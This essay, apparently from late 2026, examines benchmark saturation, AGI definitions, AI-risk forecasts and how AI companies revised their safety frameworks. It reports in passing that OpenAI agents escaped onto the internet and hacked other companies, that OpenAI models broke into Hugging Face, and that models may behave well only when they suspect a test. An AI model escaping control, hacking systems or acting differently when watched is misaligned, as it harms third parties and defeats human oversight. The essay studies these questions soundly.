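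Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems, followed in July 2025. Epoch wrote that some of them might remain "unsolved by AI for decades" (quoted in *AI co-mathematician*, 2026). The best score at launch was about 5%. It rose to 13% for GPT-5 Pro in the autumn of 2025, 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, and 48% by May 2026 for the system described in *AI co-mathematician*. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the test saturated 14 months after launch.

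The scores at the two ends of that range come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven, according to its page for the revised test. If the original answer key had marked correct answers wrong on all 19, a flawless model would have scored only about 62%, so some of the summer's rise probably came from the corrections. Epoch had also raised the models' token limit tenfold in November 2025. These changes make scores from different dates harder to compare, but correcting the answer key is a legitimate revision, and it makes the final score more trustworthy than the early ones.

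The evidence for a leak is weak, although OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath, received 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems with their solutions. Epoch AI held back the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI had and 55% of those it did not, the opposite of what a leak would produce, but the difference is not statistically significant. Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in the revised set (97.6%). Even if all seven removed problems came from the held-back group, Astra must have solved at least 12 of the remaining 13, which OpenAI had not seen unless Epoch shared more in the meantime. Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%, and its developer, Anthropic, had no access to the private problems.

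Shortcuts did play a part. Each problem has a single answer that a computer can check, so a model can sometimes reach it without a proof. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, QbitAI, 2026) reports that models had solved only three of the problems by the time of the launch, relying on correct assumptions that they did not justify. Epoch AI found that a 2011 preprint had offered a shortcut to a problem that GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was close to his own. His comparison covers one problem out of 41, and nobody has published a comparable check of the rest. But a model that could only find shortcuts could not prove new theorems, and AI systems were doing that by the autumn of 2026.

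AI's pass on Tier 4 was therefore mostly fair, and the test's makers did not reject the conclusion. When Epoch AI added a set of unsolved research problems to *FrontierMath* in January 2026, it said that AI systems were already solving problems designed for top human experts. Yang-Hui He, who wrote problems for Tier 4, accepted the result and concludes that AI can solve a well-defined research problem in any branch of mathematics about 90% of the time. That conclusion goes too far, because the people who wrote the Tier 4 problems already knew the answers.

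*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI systems 68 open problems from the list of the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem and a requirement to write each proof in Lean, a language that a computer can check. Astra solved two problems, or 3%. No human had solved any of the 68, so this score puts Astra ahead of the published record, whereas a score of 2% in 2024 meant that AI was far behind the experts. Anyone who wants to play the result down can still point to the low percentage.

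### Does narrow success now bring wider ability?

The best argument for replacing tests is that success on them repeatedly failed to bring the abilities people expected. Deep Blue's chess victory did not lead to programs that could talk about poetry, and solving Winograd schemas did not lead to reliable common sense. It would be foolish to keep drawing broad conclusions from narrow tests.

Unlike Deep Blue and AlphaGo, however, the models of 2026 were not built for a single game. OpenAI reports that Astra, which saturated Tier 4, also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and led on computer use and professional work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model explored unfamiliar games without instructions and used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. AI systems also found counterexamples to a geometry conjecture that Erdős posed in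 1946 and to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, in three or more dimensions. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, a quarter of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

Abilities are still uneven. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 170 on mathematics and 164 on software, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. But Astra is strong in both areas, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess. The objection that a system's ability is too narrow, which succeeded against chess, is now much weaker, though it has some force against claims that a model is as inventive as the best scientists.

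Hofstadter came to a similar view earlier than most. In a 2023 interview he said that progress in AI had overturned some of his core beliefs and that he feared machines would soon eclipse humanity.

Always replacing tests with harder ones can hide progress. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It replaces each test once AI catches up, to measure the gap that remains. ARC announced this rule in advance, so it is not moving the goalposts. But a new test designed around the remaining weaknesses will start with a low score, and a reader who sees only that test will conclude that little has changed.

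Scores also depend on the test conditions. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its reasoning between moves. Someone could have cited the higher score to claim that Astra passed, or the lower one to deny it.

### What depends on the definition

Arguments over whether machines are intelligent matter partly because people have tied decisions to the answer. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its 2018 charter promised that if a safety-minded rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. Under the agreement it announced with Microsoft in October 2025, some of Microsoft's rights lasted until an independent panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg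 Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*), using a term that had appeared in both the charter's safety promise and the Microsoft contract.

Forecasts of AGI also depend on how it is defined. The Free Press Journal (October 2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reported that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. His co-founder Shane Legg uses the term "Minimal AGI" for a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Digg (November 2026), in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, reported his provisional estimate of a 65% chance that such a system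 will exist before 2028.

Almost every human would fail the 1911 test, while the standard for Minimal AGI is what a typical human can do. Hassabis and Legg could therefore agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived. The 1911 test's strict cut-off date should prevent later knowledge from leaking into the training data. But a failure would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 and the model might have had too little to learn from.

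If lawmakers tie a rule to "general intelligence," a company could argue for years that its model does not qualify, because people disagree about what the term means. The European Union's AI Act mostly avoids this problem by presuming that a model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. Training computation is easier to check, but it is a poor measure of what a model can do.

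Neither the 1911 test nor Minimal AGI was designed to measure danger. A model that could never have discovered relativity may still be able to break into a power company's network, and an official waiting for "real" intelligence could discount every such ability as it appears. For risk, it is more useful to ask whether a system can do a particular harmful thing. AI companies write their danger thresholds this way, although they can revise those too.

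## Surveys and forecasts: who has changed their mind about AI risk

A probability written down in advance is harder to reinterpret later than a general claim, such as that chess requires thought. Since 2016, researchers have collected thousands of forecasts about AI from people who worry about it and people who don't. Some of the deadlines have passed, so anyone can check who was surprised and whether they changed their views as a result.

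The forecasts concern both when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. A forecaster might see a 50% chance that AI will surpass human experts by 2040 and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does, for an overall risk of 10%. News of faster progress might raise the first figure to 80% and the overall risk to 16%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about how such a system would behave. Most of the evidence that has changed forecasters' minds so far has been about the speed of progress.

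### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants forecast the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-term questions, and others were specialists in one of the risks. They made forecasts alone, argued in teams, and could win money for accuracy and for persuading others.

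The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 2%, and the median AI specialist put it at 12%. Neither group changed its views much after four months of debate.

By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers. Superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, but both groups underestimated progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the chances that they had assigned in 2022 to what AI went on to achieve:

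| Result | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each of the four results was two to four times as likely under the specialists' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. The same improvements in language models lie behind all four, so their combined ratio is probably much closer to that for a single result. If they were independent, together they would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1.

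Even 65 to 1 would be evidence about who understood the pace of AI, and only indirect evidence about who is right about extinction. The institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

The superforecasters were also cautious about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their median forecast was a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines*.

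In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. His own forecasts had also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and their errors were small enough that a reader who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done well.

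### Sceptics and worriers argue for two months

In April and May 2023 the institute tried to find out why the two sides disagreed. It recruited 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group were all specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The participants read each other's arguments, discussed them, and looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk by 2100.

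The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither the worried group nor the sceptics substantially adopted the other's view. The worried group's median forecast for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

One of the best questions they found was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude before 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants' answers implied that learning the outcome would close only about one point of the twenty-point gap, on average. The researchers attributed most of the disagreement to differences in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that extinction is extremely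 rare, while the worried group started from what a system much smarter than people could do.

To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. That would take about twenty independent signals like those in the first section's example, each 1.3 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Ten would bring the sceptic to only 1.6%, which a worried observer would probably still call dismissive. A sceptic who hardly seems to move may therefore be updating correctly from a very low starting point. The study did not settle whether that starting point was reasonable.

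The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The median sceptic saw a 30% chance, and the median worrier a 40% chance, that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years by causing extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) singled out this finding, which suggests that many of the sceptics doubted that disaster would come soon more than they doubted that AI could ever cause one.

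It would be worth asking the same 22 people again. According to Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien's (2026) review of the year since *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published, AI agents at OpenAI escaped onto the internet in May 2026 and began hacking other companies in July. These events are at least part of what the participants had said they were waiting to see.

### Researchers and expert panels

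Katja Grace and her colleagues have surveyed authors at leading AI conferences several times since 2016. In their 2022 survey, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, that date had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would lead to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in both surveys.

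Only about one in six of the researchers contacted in these surveys replied, and each survey reached a largely different set of people. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked an earlier set of researchers' forecasts and found that, as a group, they had expected six milestones too early and six too late.

Surveying the same people repeatedly is a better way to measure changes of mind. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which will run for three years and includes superforecasters and members of the public as well as experts. In its first results, the institute wrongly reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) pointed out that the survey had asked what share of the panel would pick "rapid" as the best description when 2030 came. A panellist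 who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect a fifth of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute then corrected its report, according to the comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

In 2026 the panel's experts put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). AI specialists in the 2022 tournament had said 0.35% and 5%. The lower figure for 2050 does not show that anyone became less worried, because the two groups are different people and many of the tournament's AI specialists came from circles already concerned about extinction. Still, the 2026 experts' estimates were no higher than those of the 2022 specialists, even though AI had repeatedly beaten expectations in the four years between.

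Experts who keep the same risk estimate after AI progresses faster than they expected may be normalizing deviance or exercising good judgment. Those who think fast progress makes catastrophe more likely should raise their estimates, but those who think the danger depends mainly on how people use AI could reasonably leave theirs unchanged.

### The revisions of 2026

The AI Futures Project has published its changes of mind in more detail than anyone else. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's speed. Around that time, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quoted Daniel Kokotajlo as saying that the group's timelines had already been longer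 than 2027 when it published the scenario and were now "a bit longer still".

Forecast timelines then shortened. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. The August forecast, in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, was only slightly shorter.

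The large change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest of the group, had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group also saw a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

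Their main reason was a METR report on Anthropic, published five days earlier. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, and estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the measure combines many tests, most of them with clear goals and checkable answers. METR guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a multiplier that high by November at less than 4%.

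A result that one's own model gave less than a 4% chance is a good reason to revise the model. The estimate is less certain. When METR varied its assumptions about how hard the tests were, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and at 1.1 there would be almost nothing to explain. METR called the 80% figure a guess, and the public version of its report left out the evidence that growth in computing power could not account for the change. Lifland and colleagues tried several other methods, mostly extrapolations of recent trends, and got dates from early 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods started from METR's estimate, so they do not independently confirm it.

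In November 2026, Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that Sentinel, another forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. A Defense One article with the same title (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year, and that AI was speeding up research, which could create a runaway loop.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that many people making such revisions were correcting an earlier failure to update, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their faster internal pace. Forecasters had some excuse for waiting, since AI companies gain from making their products sound powerful and METR does not. Still, Todd's scores suggest that discounting the companies' statements modestly would have been enough. Mowshowitz also worried that some people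 were now overreacting, and put the chance of the AI researcher arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, which is weak evidence about whether they would obey anyone. Yet many readers treated the report as news about danger. *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra calling it "the most important update we have gotten about AI risk" in a couple of years, bigger than that summer's attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Faster progress can increase the danger by leaving less time to make AI safe. Lifland and colleagues believe that companies are not on track to make a highly capable AI share human goals, and that they will have even less chance if it arrives next year. The report should change the estimate of danger much less for someone who thinks the safety problem is easy, or that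 solving it will take decades whatever happens.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already revised his view of the danger. In September he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). By November, according to Mowshowitz, he thought AI might take over within six to twelve months and was calling for a pause.

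### Do sceptics discount each new ability?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-developed sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, because people shaped those technologies and took decades to absorb them. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from getting those products adopted, and argue that adoption can only go as fast as organizations, laws and habits change. AI models can therefore improve quickly while their effects on the economy arrive slowly.

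They also reject the idea that a smarter system automatically escapes control. In their view, control depends on a system's power over the world, which people can limit with tools that engineers already use, such as restricted permissions, monitoring and automatic shut-offs. They expect much human work to become supervising AI. Since nobody can be sure which view of AI is right, they favor policies that make society more resilient over policies that concentrate AI in a few hands.

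On this view, high test scores are unsurprising, and ignoring them is not goalpost-moving, because Narayanan and Kapoor said beforehand that scores would not settle the matter. The drawback is that few near-term events can count against the theory. Narayanan and Kapoor did make some firm predictions, including that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections.

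Recent evidence has cast doubt on that prediction. In August 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) said they had come close, and gave their success with open mathematical problems as one reason for the change of mind. The Forecasting Research Institute had announced in July that AI agents had probably matched skilled humans on its test. That result does not show that AI agents outperform people, and Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, maintains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that people and AI work best together. A fair test would compare AI agents with teams of forecasters who have their own software, and would set in advance the margin needed to win.

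In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk with members of the AI Futures Project. The two groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, but that strong AGI built and deployed in the near future would not be normal. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, meaning rapid self-improvement hidden inside a company. The statement substantially clarified the sceptics' view by naming conditions under which it would fail. The METR report, with much of its evidence withheld, describes something that could be an early stage of that explosion. Holding both sides to the statement would require deciding now what counts as strong AGI and how fast AI research must accelerate before either side has to concede.

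### Do those who warn ignore good news?

Kokotajlo lengthened his timelines when progress fell short of his expectations, and so did Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who was also worried about AI. Greenblatt had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, but by August he had concluded that it had not happened (Greenblatt 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). The length of task that models could complete was doubling about every 135 days. This was faster than the historical rate of about every 210 days, but well short of the leap that had seemed possible.

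In October 2023, Matthew Barnett argued on the forum LessWrong that language models should have made the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) less pessimistic. MIRI's researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, had long warned that human values are too complicated to write down for a machine. In a 2007 story by Yudkowsky, a man asks a wish-granting device to get his mother out of a burning building, and it does so by blowing the building up. Barnett observed that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person. He argued that developers therefore had something close to the value function that MIRI had thought would be so hard to specify, and could question it in plain English. He claimed only that this part of alignment had turned out easier than MIRI expected, not that the whole problem was solved.

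Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the argument, because getting human values into an AI's picture of the world is different from getting the AI to want them, and MIRI had always been worried about the second. Bensinger and Soares defended the same distinction, which both had made in writing long before GPT-4. Bensinger published the post *The genie knows, but doesn't care* in 2013, and Soares's paper *The Value Learning Problem* opens by saying that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them. Their reply is not goalpost-moving by the check used for the Winograd schemas, which is whether an objection was on record before the machine succeeded.

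MIRI may still have owed some update. Knowing what people want is necessary, though not sufficient, for acting on it. If a model can judge outcomes sensibly before it is powerful enough to be dangerous, developers can also use it to check other models. MIRI could say that it had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, but that is a weaker prediction than expecting a chatbot to do so in 2023. The size of the update depends on how much of MIRI's pessimism rested on the difficulty of specifying values. Nobody wrote that down beforehand, so Barnett and his critics were left arguing over what old essays had meant.

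It would be fair to ask pessimists what observations would reassure them. Months without a warning sign should lower the estimate of danger, and so should an agent that could have cheated and did not. Pessimists can reasonably answer that weak systems behave well because they lack the ability to do harm, or that a model may behave well because it suspects a test. These answers imply that behaviour should get worse as models grow more capable, and that it should be worse when models believe nobody is watching. If pessimists assigned probabilities to these two predictions before each new model's safety tests, the results could count against them as well as for them.

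## How AI companies have revised their safety thresholds

Some AI companies have written down what they will do if their models become dangerous. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind and Meta later published their own. Because the companies date these documents, anyone can compare their promises over time and check what else was happening when those promises changed.

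### Anthropic's pause commitment

In the original policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe such as a biological attack, or if it succeeded at 50% of a set of tasks testing whether it could start to copy itself and survive without human help. ASL-3 models needed tighter security and stronger safeguards, and Anthropic promised "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not provide them.

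The 2023 policy was strict in other ways. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and it designed its tests to give a warning well before a model became dangerous. A footnote said that the danger other companies' models posed "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to," since that reasoning would lead to a race to the bottom. Anthropic allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and said it would consult governments first. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement responding to the British government, called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

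The first big revision came in October 2024. Anthropic turned the 50% rule into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing but no longer automatically require ASL-3 safeguards. It extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, and dropped a numerical safety margin that it did not know how to measure. It also added a threshold for AI that could significantly speed up AI research. In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons drawn from a year's experience. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it thought the three-month deadline produced rushed work. These look like real lessons, although the changes to testing all gave Anthropic more flexibility.

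In March 2025 Anthropic added thresholds to its policy but withdrew a 2023 commitment to define ASL-4 before first training an ASL-3 model. It now thought the commitment too complicated, because dangerous abilities do not emerge together in distinct levels. Seven weeks later it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, while ASL-4 was still largely undefined.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it launched with ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic also narrowed the range of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that someone seeking help with a biological weapon was more likely to trick the public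 version into cooperating than to steal a copy.

The reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic cited no new finding to explain why it reached this view that week. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that quietly relaxing a standard at the last minute to meet it defeats the purpose of a safety policy. He added that outsiders did not know how many employees the exclusion covered. Anthropic did keep the main promise in place, and the first page of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

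### Version 3.0 and the threshold Anthropic then met

Anthropic ended that commitment on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally. For AI that could double the pace of AI progress, it recommends that the industry protect its models even from attackers backed by the most powerful states. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious research projects on how to achieve such security.

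In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold its own back until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has made it safe, it will hold its own back until it has done the same.

Suppose, however, that Anthropic has a highly capable model, two rivals have made equally capable models safe, and a third has not. Neither promise would apply, because Anthropic would not be in the lead and one rival would not be safe. The promises also don't apply if Anthropic lacks good evidence about what other companies are doing. The burden of proof is now on the people who want to stop, as it was on the night before the Challenger launch.

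Anthropic strengthened its disclosure rules. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models are equally risky. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing, it must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps govern the company. Some reports need an external reviewer, and since April 2026 the trust has had the power to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. That month Anthropic also clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate.

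On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its new rules. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before. It also reviewed the company's August risk report and found that the report had understated the acceleration.

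The 2025 policy had a closely related threshold, for AI that could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy such a model until the required safeguards were ready. By the time it met the threshold, it had dropped that promise and kept only plans, reports and reviews. This fits the definition of goalpost-moving, but Anthropic justified the change by arguing that stopping on its own had become the wrong response, not by claiming that the threshold was unmet or that the danger had shrunk.

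### OpenAI's framework and its rivals

OpenAI's 2023 framework rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical on cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced it on 15 April 2025, the day before OpenAI released its o3 model. The new version keeps only the High and Critical levels and tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself.

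OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk when it updated its safety framework. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, to be tracked, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The criteria are sensible for bioweapons, but they make it easy to leave out harms that build up slowly. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later.

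*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) also says that OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 footnote had rejected this kind of comparison altogether.

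Outside readers were divided about the rest of the text. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a comparison of the two versions, welcomed the new framework's attention to models that misbehave inside the company before release. But it judged that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, regretted the loss of the two lower levels, which had helped people compare a model's abilities with those of earlier models.

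OpenAI also put off specifying safeguards for the Critical level. Its framework required the company to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its forthcoming model, Astra. A model is at this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

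Eleven days later, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework. By then it had paused some training and tightened its security rules, but work on Astra that met the new rules continued. In July, OpenAI models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI described the changes as part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the breach. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had in July disbanded the team responsible for this work. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

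OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared on 1 September that the model met the Critical level. OpenAI did not raise the threshold to avoid crossing it, and released the model two days later with stronger protections, described in its *Safety overview* (2026). The release came 27 days after the first warning. Because the 2025 framework had not specified what safeguards a Critical model needed, OpenAI decided what was sufficient while preparing the launch.

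OpenAI does not appear to have published the promised new framework by early December 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it issued on 18 November, describes the layers of protection the company uses from training to release but does not set new thresholds. It is therefore too early to tell whether the new framework will tighten or relax the 2025 rules.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Under Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, the company would put further development or deployment on hold, or take other steps to stop a model from becoming dangerous without protection, if the model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. The second version, on 4 February 2025, added that Google's adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether" organizations "across the field adopt similar protocols". Google argued that some safeguards have much less value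 to society unless every developer uses them. For example, protecting one company's model from thieves does little good if they can steal an equally capable model elsewhere.

Google made its promise more conditional about two months before OpenAI's clause on rivals and a year before Anthropic's rewrite. The third version of Google's policy, in September 2025, extended the promise to new dangers, including manipulation and models that resist human control.

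Meta made its thresholds depend on competitors from the start. Its Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, based them on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model could already help someone build a weapon, an equally capable Meta model would not meet that test. Meta did promise to stop developing a model that reached its critical level. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine AI companies, lists Meta with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among those that have since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. For Meta this is the index's judgment, and the case is less clear than for the other three.

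### Bans on military use

The same four companies also retreated from earlier bans on military use. OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of forbidden uses in January 2024. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November. On 4 February 2025, the day it published its second safety framework, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, citing a "global competition taking place for AI leadership". Anthropic took on defence work but kept limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

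These cases show that companies can loosen their published limits when governments become customers and geopolitical rivalry grows. The limits were not capability thresholds, however, and a company can decide that supplying a democratic government is right without any new finding about safety. Anthropic did keep its remaining limits. According to the Future of Life Institute, it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract.

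Even when a company keeps to a safety limit, that limit may cover less than the public expects. The institute reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, faced questions about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He did not know how the military had used the company's system, but maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

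### The case for the revisions

Anthropic has given the fullest defence of revising its thresholds. In its explanation of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that thresholds had been much harder to apply than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, since knowing the theory is different from making a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

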